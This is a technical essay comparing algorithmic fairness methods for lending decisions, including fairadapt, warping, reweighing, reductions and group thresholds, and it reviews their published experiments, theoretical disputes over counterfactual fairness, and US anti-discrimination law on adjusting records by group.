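Reweighing gives each record the weight P(A)P(Y)/P(A, Y), which is how common its combination of group and outcome would be if the two were independent, divided by how common it actually is. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female borrowers, and 80% of the men and 60% of the women repaid. Women who repaid get a weight of 0.35/0.30, about 1.17, and women who defaulted get 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. In the weighted data, 70% of each sex repaid.

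On the Adult data, no alternative beat fairadapt on both accuracy and the parity gap. On the COMPAS data, reweighing did slightly better than fairadapt, and the reductions method with its loosest limit did about as well. Fairadapt doesn't adjust the labels of test data, so accuracy here means agreement with the actual outcomes, which makes this test more demanding than some of the later ones.

Reweighing and the reductions method used logistic regression, while the two baselines used forests. Some of the differences in accuracy may therefore come from the type of model rather than the fairness method.

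Plečko and Meinshausen also used the simulated data with five independent features described earlier, with 5,000 training records and ten repetitions. Reweighing was more accurate than fairadapt with no resolving variables, but it removed only part of the disparity. Reweighing doesn't change anyone's features, so a new applicant from the disadvantaged group still has lower values and tends to get a lower score. Reweighing may be more accurate partly because it leaves some of the disparity. The reductions method did poorly on these data at every limit they tried.

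### Simulated loans and real mortgages

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, co-written by Bothmann, one of the inventors of residual-based warping, tests both fairadapt and warping. The first test uses 25 simulated datasets of 10,000 credit applications. Each has a matching simulated "fair world", in which the protected attribute has no effect on the size of the loan, the applicant's debt or the outcome. The second test uses 83,808 mortgage applications made in Wisconsin in 2022 by Black and non-Hispanic white people, for which no fair world is available.

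The experiments used gradient-boosted trees, a model that combines many small decision trees, trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The fairness scores below are 1 minus the difference between the groups, so a score of 1 means no difference. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

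| Data used for training and testing | Demographic parity | Equal false positive rates | Equal false negative rates | Equal precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, original | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Simulation, fair world | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.897 |
| Simulation, fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.886 |
| Simulation, warping | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.893 |
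| Mortgages, original | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| Mortgages, fairadapt | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.712 |
| Mortgages, warping | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.713 |

Fairadapt cut the parity gap from 17.5 to 1.8 percentage points in the simulations and from 19.1 to 1.1 points in the mortgage data, while AUC hardly changed. However, the AUCs of 0.716 and 0.712 measure performance on different tasks, because each model predicted the labels in its own version of the data.

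The mortgage AUC would be uninformative even without this problem, because only 5.2% of the applicants were Black. Fairadapt raised the share of Black applicants labelled as approved from 48.6% to 67.7%, close to the 67.9% for white applicants. This changed the labels of about 19% of Black applicants but only about 1% of all applicants, so AUC would barely change even if fairadapt had relabelled the wrong people.

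Fairadapt also adjusted the debt-to-income ratio incompletely. Before adjustment, a high ratio was more common among Black applicants (70.2%) than among white applicants (62.9%). After fairadapt, the figure for Black applicants was 66.5%, so about half the difference remained. Differences in age and gender, which neither fairadapt nor warping adjusts, could explain some of the remaining difference, but warping used the same causal graph and removed the difference completely.

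The mortgage label records whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it, so a model trained on it learns to imitate loan officers. The experiment can show that fairadapt makes the model treat the two groups more equally, but not whether the additional Black borrowers would repay or what the policy would cost a bank. The team also used only six of more than 100 variables and left out the applicant's income. If income affects both the debt-to-income ratio and the lender's decision, it is a hidden confounder.

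### Does the trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappear?

The team claims that adjusting the data resolves both the conflict between fairness and accuracy and the conflict between the group criteria. They argue that the group criteria conflict because the groups have different rates of positive outcomes, so a predictor can satisfy all the criteria if an analyst changes the labels until the rates are equal. The mathematics is right, but the conflict returns when someone checks the predictions against the original outcomes.

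To test the first claim, the team trained 11 models on the original data, each with a larger penalty than the last for differences between the groups' average predictions. As the predictions became more equal, AUC fell on the original test data but rose on data from the simulated fair world and on test data adjusted by fairadapt or warping. The pattern was the same for the mortgage data, though the changes were small. The team concluded that both methods had successfully approximated the fair world.

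An invented example shows why the pattern reverses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay. Of the 40 women who would default, the adjustment relabels 20 as "repaid". One model approves exactly the 140 people who would repay. A second model approves those 140 and the 20 relabelled women.

| Model | Parity gap | Correct by actual labels | Correct by adjusted labels |
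|---|---|---|---|
| Approves only people who would repay | 20 points | 200 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Also approves the relabelled women | 0 | 180 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

By the adjusted labels, the fairer model is also the more accurate one. The lender would still lose money on 20 more loans.

The same reversal would usually appear if the analyst chose the 20 women at random. Once both groups have the same rate of positive labels, a model that scores women lower than men makes unnecessary mistakes, so equalising the two groups' scores tends to raise AUC. Fairadapt's relabelling is also partly random. A rising AUC on adjusted data is therefore good evidence that the groups' outcomes are now equal, but it tells us almost nothing about whether the method changed the right records.

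The best argument for adjusted labels is that the original labels can be wrong. If a loan officer rejected a Black applicant because of her race, a model that approves her would be scored as wrong on the original mortgage data. Accuracy against those labels partly measures agreement with discrimination, so an analyst has good reason to distrust it. The argument is weaker when the label is repayment. Discrimination by employers may have caused a woman's default, but she still defaulted, and the lender has to cover the loss. A lender should report accuracy against both sets of labels, so that anyone can see how much accuracy it is giving up and why.

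### Recovering a known fair world

Simulations, unlike real data, can test whether a method recovers the fair world, because the analyst knows what that world looks like. Bothmann and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 10,000 training records and 1,000 test records. Sex and age affected loan size, whether the applicant had small savings, and whether the applicant was a good credit risk. In the fair world, women's values followed the men's distributions.

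The team also simulated a situation in which sex affected age, but gave both methods a graph with no arrow from sex to age. The table shows how often a statistical test at the 5% significance level found a difference between the adjusted data and the fair world. The gap is the difference between men's and women's average predicted chance of being a good risk, and the range covers the middle 95% of simulations.

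| | Warping, correct graph | Fairadapt, correct graph | Warping, missing arrow | Fairadapt, missing arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount differs from fair world | 0% | 8.8% | 17% | 12% |
| Savings differ | 0.4% | 27.6% | 4% | 93% |
| Risk differs | 0% | 17.9% | 0% | 90% |
| Gap before adjustment | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Gap after adjustment | −0.002 | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Range of the gap after adjustment | −0.015 to 0.012 | −0.027 to 0.029 | 0.020 to 0.051 | 0.024 to 0.088 |
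| Correlation with individual ranks in the fair world | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

This is the clearest published case of fairadapt performing poorly. With the arrow missing from the graph, fairadapt failed to reproduce the fair distributions of savings and risk in about nine out of ten simulations. It left about a third of the gap in predictions, while warping left about a fifth. Both methods used the same wrong graph, so the difference between them must come from how they estimate the adjusted values.

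With the correct graph, fairadapt left an average gap slightly closer to zero than warping did, although Bothmann and colleagues write that it reduced discrimination less. Fairadapt's results varied about twice as much as warping's from one simulation to the next, which matters to a lender who will run the method only once.

Warping also had a considerable advantage because its models used the same types of equation that had generated the data, while fairadapt had to learn the relationships with a random forest on default settings. A real lender doesn't know which equations produced its data. A fairer comparison would include data that fit neither method's assumptions, and Bothmann and colleagues call for tests with other graphs and models.

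One appendix result favours fairadapt. Bothmann and colleagues compared the sexes on accuracy, precision, false positives, true positives and the rate of positive predictions, counting a check as passed if the ratio between the sexes was within about 5% of equality. Warping passed 4.7 of the five checks on average when women were moved to the men's distributions, but only 2.5 when men were moved to the women's. Fairadapt passed 4.3 in both directions. The team warns that such checks can't prove or disprove that a method works, but warping's drop seems hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the direction of the adjustment has no relevant effect on performance.

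In these simulations, the researchers write the equations for the fair world and use the same random seed in both worlds to link each simulated woman to her counterpart in the fair world. The experiments can therefore show that a method recovers the counterfactuals the researchers built in, but even a perfect score would not show whether real women would keep their ranks in a fair world.

### Who gained most in the German credit data?

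Bothmann and colleagues next applied both methods to 1,000 records of German loan applicants, with the same assumed graph. They trained logistic regressions on 800 records and tested them on 200.

| | Original data | Warping | Fairadapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for men | 71% | 70% | 72% |
| Accuracy for women | 71% | 75% | 69% |
| Group checks passed, out of five | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Computing time | not reported | 0.28 seconds | 1.25 seconds |

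Leaving sex out of the original model was enough to pass three of the checks. The difference in women's accuracy, six percentage points in favor of warping, amounts to about four people if about 31% of the test applicants were women, as in the full dataset. The two methods also predict different adjusted labels, and Bothmann and colleagues caution against ranking models from different worlds by their performance.

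Warping and fairadapt give different results for individuals, even with the same data and graph. Each method produces a ranking of people by how much their predictions changed, and Bothmann and colleagues interpret those at the top as the people who suffered most from discrimination. The top four in warping's ranking are women between 20 and 22 years old. The top four in fairadapt's ranking are women between 24 and 37, so nobody is in both groups.

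All eight women originally had small savings, and the adjusted data no longer records any of them that way. Savings is a yes-or-no feature here, so fairadapt randomly chooses which of several similar women benefit. Another run could easily put other women at the top of the list. A regulator looking for victims of discrimination shouldn't rely on such a list without repeating the adjustment many times.

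Fairadapt also changed predictions for men, the baseline group, even though it left their records unchanged. One 68-year-old man's predicted chance of being a good risk fell from 42% to 33% because the model had been retrained on adjusted data. A lender using fairadapt therefore can't promise that decisions about the baseline group will stay the same.

### Do different methods give the same answer?

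Fernandes Machado and colleagues compared fairadapt with joint optimal transport and their own method, sequential transport, on three datasets. They trained logistic regressions on the original records, with and without the protected attribute. They then replaced each disadvantaged person's record with its counterfactual version and measured the average change in the prediction.

Besides race, the law school data contain only two features, undergraduate grades and an admissions test score. The Adult and COMPAS data also contain categorical features and counts. A positive number in the table means that the predicted probability rose.

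| Dataset and model | Joint transport | Fairadapt | Sequential transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, with race | +0.373 | +0.381 | +0.372 |
| Law school, without race | +0.182 | +0.192 | +0.182 |
| Adult, with sex | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.29 |
| Adult, without sex | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| COMPAS, with race | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| COMPAS, without race | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The three methods agree closely on the law school data, which suggests that the software works correctly. But all three match distributions while changing people's feature values as little as possible in some sense, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

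The methods' estimates don't agree on the other datasets. For women in the Adult data, the estimated effect of changing sex ranges from 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the method. For non-white defendants in the COMPAS data, even the direction of the effect differs. Joint transport implies that the model would have predicted they were less likely to reoffend if they had been white, and sequential transport implies the opposite. Fairadapt and sequential transport used the same causal graph here, so the graph can't be the reason they differ. The most likely cause is how they handle categories and counts, since sequential transport may draw a new category without regard to the person's original one.

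This experiment also shows that adjustment can increase some errors, measured against actual outcomes. Before the adjustment, the Adult model with sex as an input wrongly predicted a high income for 1% of the women who didn't have one. With fairadapt's counterfactual records, this rose to 23%, compared with 10% for men. The model also correctly identified 74% of the women who did have high incomes, up from 26%. An employer or lender might accept the additional errors to correct a disadvantage, but an evaluation on adjusted labels would not have revealed them.

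### Independent tests are scarce

Most of the evidence on fairadapt comes from its inventors or from researchers who were proposing another method. Inventors usually know how to tune their own method and often run the others on default settings, so these comparisons may favor the researchers' own methods.

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) describes a benchmark specifically for pre-processing methods, with five datasets that include Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. It covers reweighing and three other methods, but not fairadapt or any other method that uses a causal graph. The included method most similar to fairadapt is the column-by-column rank matching of Feldman and colleagues, listed as "disparate impact remover".

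The benchmark's results depend heavily on the choice of measure. On the Adult data, the share of women with a positive label was 19.5 percentage points lower than the share of men, both before and after rank matching. Oldfield and colleagues interpret this as evidence that preserving ranks is not enough to correct the disparity. But rank matching changes features, not labels, so comparing labels couldn't have detected any effect. Another method in the benchmark, which replaces records with a learned representation, achieved perfect parity on the German data by labelling all 1,000 applicants as good risks, but giving everyone the same label always produces parity.

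Applied studies have rarely used causal adjustment either. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, found ten studies that intervened before training. Most resampled or reweighted patients, and one used the disparate impact remover. The review does not describe any of them as adjusting features with a causal graph.

A lender could produce better evidence than any of these studies by lending to a random sample of the applicants whom the adjusted model approves and the original model rejects, then recording who repays. These repayment records, unlike labels created by the method, would show how well the adjusted model picks borrowers and how much the policy costs, though not what anyone would have earned as a man.

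## How does adjusting the data compare with constraining the model or correcting its outputs?

The main advantage of adjusting the features is that every model trained on them later inherits the result. Let X̃ be the adjusted features and f any model that uses only them. For any set B of possible predictions,

P(f(X̃) ∈ B | A = a) = P(X̃ ∈ f⁻¹(B) | A = a),

where f⁻¹(B) is the set of records for which the prediction falls in B. If the adjusted features are independent of sex, the right side is the same for men and women, so the left side must be too. This holds for a linear regression, a neural network or a loan officer's rule of thumb. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore let users choose any classifier. A lender who constrains one model during training has to repeat the work whenever it replaces the model.

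### When the guarantee fails

The lender must adjust every new applicant's data as well as the training data. If it adjusted only the training data in the worked example, a salary threshold of 40 thousand would approve 61% of men but only 27% of women.

Adding an unadjusted column can also break the guarantee. Suppose an analyst adds the original salaries back alongside the adjusted ones to improve accuracy. The two columns are identical for men and differ for nearly all women, so a model can infer almost every applicant's sex. A column can cause this problem even if it is unrelated to sex by itself. For example, men and women may be equally likely to have children, but having children may go with higher pay for men and lower pay for women. A model could then learn something about sex by combining that column with adjusted salary, unless the adjustment had taken children into account.

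Errors in the adjustment carry over to every model trained on the adjusted data. Suppose women's adjusted salaries still average 1 thousand less than men's, with the same normal spread. The largest parity gap that a rule based on adjusted salary alone can produce is then 5.5 percentage points, which occurs with a threshold of 41.5 thousand. In general, the limit is the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of records. With groups of equal size, the best possible classifier guesses people's sex from the adjusted features with accuracy (1 + δ)/2, which is 52.8% here. A lender can therefore test for leftover differences before training a lending model, using a method like that of Feldman and colleagues.

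### Building the requirement into training

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) doubt that one transformed dataset can serve all learning algorithms, and say that pre-processing methods leave substantial unfairness in practice. The inheritance argument doesn't apply to the pre-processing methods they tested, reweighing and relabelling, because neither changes anyone's features.

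Their own method looks for the most accurate classifier that keeps each group's approval rate within a chosen limit of the overall rate. It reduces this problem to a series of ordinary training runs in which different mistakes have different costs:

1. Train a classifier with a cost of 1 for every wrong decision.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate. If the classifier approves men too often and women too rarely, add a charge for approving a man and a discount for approving a woman.
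3. Train again with the new costs.
4. Repeat, raising the charges fastest where the violation is largest, until further changes to the classifiers or the charges would gain almost nothing.
5. Keep the whole collection of classifiers and pick one at random for each decision.

For demographic parity, rejecting applicant i costs 1 if the applicant would have repaid, and approving applicant i costs

1{applicant i defaults} + λ_{Aᵢ}/p_{Aᵢ} − Σₐ λₐ.

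Here p is the group's share of the data, and λ is the current penalty, which is positive for a group the classifier approves too often. If the data has equal numbers of men and women, and λ is 0.1 for men and −0.1 for women, approving a man adds 0.2 to the loss and approving a woman subtracts 0.2. A classifier that knows each applicant's sex would approve men whose chance of repaying is above 60% and women whose chance is above 40%.

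The method also works if the classifier isn't given people's sex, which is its main practical advantage. The classifier then relies on features typical of men or women. If 80% of the people with a certain record are men, the threshold for that record is 56%. A woman with that record faces a stricter test than most women because her record is more typical of men. Feature adjustment avoids this, but it requires the lender to ask her sex.

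Agarwal and colleagues prove that the violation on new data exceeds the chosen limit by an amount that shrinks, for most types of model, with the square root of the group's size. Small groups therefore get weaker protection. The limit applies to the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate, so two groups' rates can differ by up to twice the limit (*BiMi Sheets*, 2025).

A lender who does not want to choose classifiers at random can instead try a grid of penalties for unfairness and keep the single best classifier. With two groups and demographic parity, this means searching over one number. With four groups, the search covers three numbers, or six for equalized odds, which the inventors consider too much computation. The original method handles only yes-or-no outcomes and usually one fairness criterion at a time. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*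 (2026) aims to remove both limits.

### Setting a threshold for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the model alone and change how the lender uses the model's scores. Under their simpler criterion, equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of men as of women among those who would repay. The lender picks a target share, such as 90%, and uses past records to set one threshold for men and another for women, so that 90% of the repayers in each group score above their group's threshold.

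Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default, and two fixed thresholds can rarely satisfy both conditions. The lender then has to add randomness. Suppose it has only a model's yes-or-no decisions, which are less accurate for women:

| Share approved | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who would repay | 90% | 80% |
| Of those who would default | 30% | 40% |

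The lender would need a better model to bring the error rates for women down to those for men. With the current model, it can satisfy equalized odds by randomly rejecting about 13% of the men the model approves and randomly approving 20% of the men it rejects. This makes the men's error rates match the women's but doesn't help any women.

Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this. The lender's profits now depend on how well the model works for the group it serves worst, so the lender has an incentive to collect better data about women. But that incentive is only as strong as the lost profit, and in the meantime the lender turns down some good customers at random. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) also points out that members of one group can't get the random odds that the lender offers another group.

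Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting the outputs can produce the best possible predictor with equalized odds, using only the score and the person's sex, if the score is the true probability of repayment given the person's features and sex. Real scores are less accurate than that. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, group thresholds removed almost all of the disparity but sometimes caused more errors than the reductions method did at a similar level of disparity.

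### Comparing the three

| | Fairadapt | Reductions | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Counterfactual fairness if people keep their ranks; demographic parity if nothing is resolving and sex is a root of the graph | Demographic parity, equalized odds and similar limits on group rates, but not calibration | Demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity |
| Access to the model | None, but the lender must control its inputs | The lender must be able to retrain it many times | Scores or decisions only |
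| Protected attribute at prediction time | Required | Not required | Required |
| Control over the balance with accuracy | Indirect, through the choice of resolving variables | A numerical limit | Little in the standard version, which enforces the criterion fully |
| Audit | Group distributions and individual records are open to inspection, but nobody can test the counterfactuals | Group rates are easy to check, but individual decisions are hard to explain | Thresholds and group rates are easy to check |

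Oldfield and colleagues list better privacy compliance as one advantage of pre-processing. That may be true of reweighing, which needs the protected attribute only for training, but not of fairadapt.

Feature adjustment is also closer to group thresholds than the table suggests. In the worked example, a woman with e years of education and a salary of s thousand has an adjusted salary of 4 − 0.4e + 1.2s thousand. If the lender requires an adjusted salary above 40 thousand, men need an actual salary above 40 thousand, while women need one above 30 + e/3 thousand, which is 35 thousand with 15 years of education and 34 thousand with 12. The lender seems to apply one rule to everybody, but it could get the same decisions from an already trained model by giving women a lower threshold that depends on their education.

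### Equalized odds on the original labels

A lender who wants equalized odds should not expect to get it by adjusting features. Let t be the share of repaying applicants the lender approves, f the share of defaulting applicants it approves, and rₐ the share of group a that repays. If t and f are the same for both groups, the approval rate in group a is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = f + (t − f)rₐ.

Suppose 80% of men and 60% of women repay their loans. Under equalized odds, a lender approves the same share of repayers in both sexes, and the same share of defaulters. The overall approval rates for men and women can then be equal only if repayers and defaulters are approved at the same rate, which means that the decisions carry no information about repayment. An informative model that satisfies demographic parity must therefore violate equalized odds. For example, a lender could approve 70% of each sex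 by approving 80% of repaying men and 30% of defaulting men, but 90% of repaying women and 40% of defaulting women.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* proves that equalized odds holds on adjusted labels, because the labels and predictions are jointly independent of the protected attribute. The proof doesn't apply to the original labels, which still depend on that attribute.

Plečko and Meinshausen describe one case in which equalized odds does follow. The protected attribute affects the outcome, the outcome affects the features, and the analyst accepts the outcome as fair. For example, an illness might be more common among women and cause certain symptoms. A diagnosis based only on those symptoms then satisfies equalized odds without any adjustment by fairadapt. In the lender's graph, the features affect the outcome instead, because education and salary come before repayment.

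Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups' outcomes differ. A lender who trusts its repayment records and thinks they show what applicants deserve should choose equalized odds or equal opportunity, and either constrain the model or correct its outputs. Feature adjustment suits a lender who thinks the difference in repayment between groups is itself part of the unfairness.

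### Causal methods during and after training

An analyst can also apply causal criteria without adjusting the training data. Nabi and Shpitser, as an earlier section explained, limit a path-specific effect while fitting the model. A recent alternative penalises changes in individual predictions. Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, consider a bank, an employer and a credit bureau that hold different information about the same people and can't share it. The method needs no causal graph, but someone must sort the features into those the protected attribute doesn't affect, those that may legitimately change with it, and proxies that should not pass on its influence. During training, the software generates a counterfactual version of each record and minimises

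prediction error + λ × (difference between the actual and counterfactual predictions).

The weight λ lets the user trade accuracy against consistency. On credit, health and criminal justice data, the method produced up to 98% fewer flipped decisions than strong baselines, with equal or better accuracy. But penalizing differences doesn't guarantee a consistent decision for any particular person. Counting flipped decisions also requires counterfactual records, so the reliability of the 98% figure depends on the method used to generate them.

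After training, the lender can use the plug-in method from an earlier section, which averages the predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual records. This method doesn't constrain the model and could even be applied to one the lender has bought. The lender still needs the counterfactual record and each group's share of the population, which it uses to weight the average.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* avoids the weights and produces a range instead of a single number. Ordinary conformal prediction measures a model's errors on past cases that it was not trained on, then makes the range wide enough to cover a chosen share of new outcomes. With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The fair version changes how it measures error:

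1. For each past case, calculate the error from the actual record and from the counterfactual record, and average the two.
2. Find the margin from these averages in the usual way.
3. For a new applicant, keep every possible outcome whose average error is within the margin.

Suppose a model predicts that the lender's applicant will repay 4.5 thousand a year on her actual record and 5.2 thousand on her record as a man. The method averages the two predictions to get 4.85 thousand, and a margin of 0.8 thousand on either side gives a range of 4.05 to 5.65 thousand. Had she been a man, the method would have averaged the same two predictions, so her range would have been the same. The method can also use the larger or the smaller of the two errors.

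The fairness guarantee assumes that the noise terms are independent of the protected attribute and that a person's features and group determine those terms exactly. The coverage guarantee requires only that past and new cases be interchangeable, because conformal prediction works with any fixed measure of error. If the lender is wrong about what an applicant would be like as a man, her range may be unfair, but the ranges will still contain 90% of actual outcomes on average over all applicants. Unlike accuracy on adjusted labels, this guarantee applies to real repayments.

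### Is counterfactual fairness only demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness amounts to a much simpler criterion, demographic parity. If they are right, all these causal methods are unnecessary. One direction of their argument is fairly simple, because a prediction that depends only on noise terms independent of the protected attribute is itself independent of that attribute.

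The proof of the other direction starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and defines its output as a person's "latent variable". Demographic parity makes this variable independent of the protected attribute. A new predictor that returns the latent variable therefore gives the same output when the attribute changes, so it is counterfactually fair.

They also tested two simple methods on the law school data. Both find the position of a student's predicted grade within the student's own group and move the grade to the same position in the whole population. Their typical error was about 0.92, compared with 0.94 for Kusner and colleagues' method of inferring each student's knowledge and 0.88 for a model with no fairness requirement. The simple methods also keep the order of students within each group, while the causal methods changed it considerably.

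Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies as a co-author of the original paper on counterfactual fairness. Silva's counterexample uses one feature X, normally distributed in each group, and the prediction

Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A,

where μ_A and σ_A are the mean and standard deviation in the person's own group. This prediction has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation ρ between a person's value in one group and the value the same person would have had in the other. If ρ = 1, as quantile preservation assumes, the prediction never changes. If ρ is lower, the prediction does change, and the data can't reveal ρ.

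Silva thinks the proof goes wrong by treating a mathematical construction as a cause. Calling a model's output a latent variable doesn't show that it would have stayed the same if the person had belonged to another group. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a parity predictor can violate counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the causal model. In their setting, the analyst has only the predictor and may choose the causal model. So they show that the predictor is fair under some causal model, but a lender wants to know whether it is fair under the true one.

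Counterfactual fairness doesn't always imply demographic parity, either. Kusner and colleagues note that parity may not follow if the recorded data don't determine the noise terms exactly. It can also fail when the protected attribute shares a cause with the features, or when the analyst exempts some causal paths. If the lender's female customers are younger because of its advertising, a model that uses age can be counterfactually fair and still give women lower scores on average.

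The experiments don't settle the dispute. Predictions from the noise terms of Kusner and colleagues' third model failed a test of demographic parity, and Rosenblatt and Witter count this failure against counterfactual fairness. Silva replies that the failure shows only that the fitted causal model was wrong. On the changed order of students, Silva finds that even an ordinary regression ranks the law students very differently from how their true grades would rank them, because the data are poor predictors of grades.

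Rosenblatt and Witter are still right that a lender who cares only about approval rates has little use for a causal graph. The lender needs causal assumptions to exempt education from adjustment, or to tell an effect of sex apart from a difference that happened to arise from how the loans were advertised.

### Do causal criteria leave everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They show that policies meeting popular causal fairness criteria are almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that everyone with certain reasonable aims would prefer the same alternative policy.

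In their main example, a college can admit only a limited share of applicants, knows their test scores and race, and may use both. People judge a policy by adding up, over the admitted students, the value

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × 1{belongs to the underrepresented group},

where λ ≥ 0 is how much the person values diversity. Different people may have different values of λ. For almost every possible population, any policy that meets one of the causal criteria produces fewer graduates and less diversity than the college could otherwise achieve. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they make up a negligible part of all the possible distributions. The result covers counterfactual and path-specific fairness, as well as causal versions of criteria such as equalized odds.

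This can happen in the lender's example. Suppose the chance of repayment rises with actual salary and depends on nothing else. One woman has 18 years of education and earns 35.5 thousand, and another has 12 years and earns 34.5 thousand. Their adjusted salaries are 39.4 and 40.6 thousand, so a threshold of 40 thousand rejects the first woman and approves the second. If the lender approved the first woman instead of the second, it would expect more repaid loans and lend to just as many women. Anyone who cares only about repayment and the number of women approved would prefer this, whatever weight they give to each.

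Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that one prominent criterion forces the college to admit all applicants with the same probability, regardless of their qualifications. The earlier degree example, in which 50% of men and 40% of women have a degree, shows how a criterion can lead to a lottery. Suppose the lender knows only each applicant's sex and whether they have a degree, and people would keep their ranks. Counterfactual fairness then has these consequences:

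- Every woman with a degree would have had one as a man, so women and men with degrees must have the same chance of approval.
- Every man without a degree would have lacked one as a woman, so men and women without degrees must have the same chance.
- One in five men with a degree would have lacked one as a woman. The chance for men with degrees must therefore equal 80% of the chance for women with degrees plus 20% of the chance for women without.

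All three hold only if everybody has the same chance of approval. Fairadapt's random draw avoids giving everyone the same chance, but it does so by violating the criterion. If the lender approves everyone whose adjusted record shows a degree, it approves every man with a degree. Had these men been women, four in five would still have had a degree and been approved. The other one in five would have had no degree and only a one-in-six chance of receiving one in the draw, so the average chance of approval for the whole group would have been 83%.

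This problem doesn't arise with continuous features if quantile preservation holds, because each woman's record then corresponds to exactly one man's record. The lender must treat the two alike but can treat different pairs differently. The policy isn't dominated in the simplest case, where salary is the only feature and higher earners repay more often. A threshold on adjusted salary then approves the applicants of each sex who are most likely to repay. As long as the lowest-earning woman approved is less likely to repay than the lowest-earning man approved, the lender can't approve more women without losing repaid loans. If the adjustment also includes education, swaps like the one above become possible.

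Silva replies that counterfactual fairness was never meant to deliver Pareto optimal decisions. It determines which information a prediction may use, and an institution can pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake from some group, when it turns predictions into decisions. This is a reasonable account of the criterion's purpose, but if the final decisions must also be counterfactually fair, they can still fall short of Pareto optimality.

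A defender of adjustment can instead reject the list of aims. The woman with 12 years of education earns slightly more than the average for women with her schooling, while the woman with 18 years earns over 10 thousand less than the average for hers. Someone who thinks applicants deserve credit for what they have achieved from their starting point has a reason to prefer the first woman, and u(x) leaves that reason out. The lender can calculate how many expected repayments it would lose by acting on this preference if it compares the adjusted policy with the policy that has the most expected repayments while approving the same numbers of women and men.

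## May a decision-maker lawfully adjust people's features by group?

Anyone who uses fairadapt to make real decisions has to look up each applicant's sex or race and change some records because of it. Suppose a man and a woman both apply for a loan with 15 years of education and a salary of 45 thousand, and the lender requires an adjusted salary of 50 thousand. Fairadapt raises her salary to 52 thousand and leaves his at 45 thousand, so the lender approves her and rejects him, although it would have approved him if he had listed his sex as female.

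In the United States, an ordinary lender or employer that adjusted people's features by group would probably be breaking the law. In the European Union, the adjustment would need an exception for positive action, which may not cover it. No court in either place seems to have ruled on fairadapt or a similar method, so both conclusions are based on rules about tests, promotions and credit.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

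American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that harms one group more without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. According to Justia's summary, the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the company's diploma and test requirements, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements excluded Black workers more often and had no proven connection to the jobs.

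Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, now contains a procedure for such cases. A worker first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by identifying a suitable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

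Feature adjustment reduces disparate impact by treating people differently according to their group, which is disparate treatment. Business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination, and a worker usually needs to show only that race or sex was "a motivating factor". These protections also cover men and white people, and in 2025 the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof.

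A court would normally compare the woman with a man who has the same record, and fairadapt is designed to treat those two people differently. Plečko and Meinshausen would instead compare her with herself as a man, who would have had a better record.

### The ban on adjusting test scores

Congress has already outlawed a practice very similar to rank matching. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which refers jobseekers to employers, encouraged state offices to convert aptitude-test scores into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. Congress responded in 1991 with a ban that is still in Title VII. Anyone selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions may not change their scores on employment-related tests, set different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

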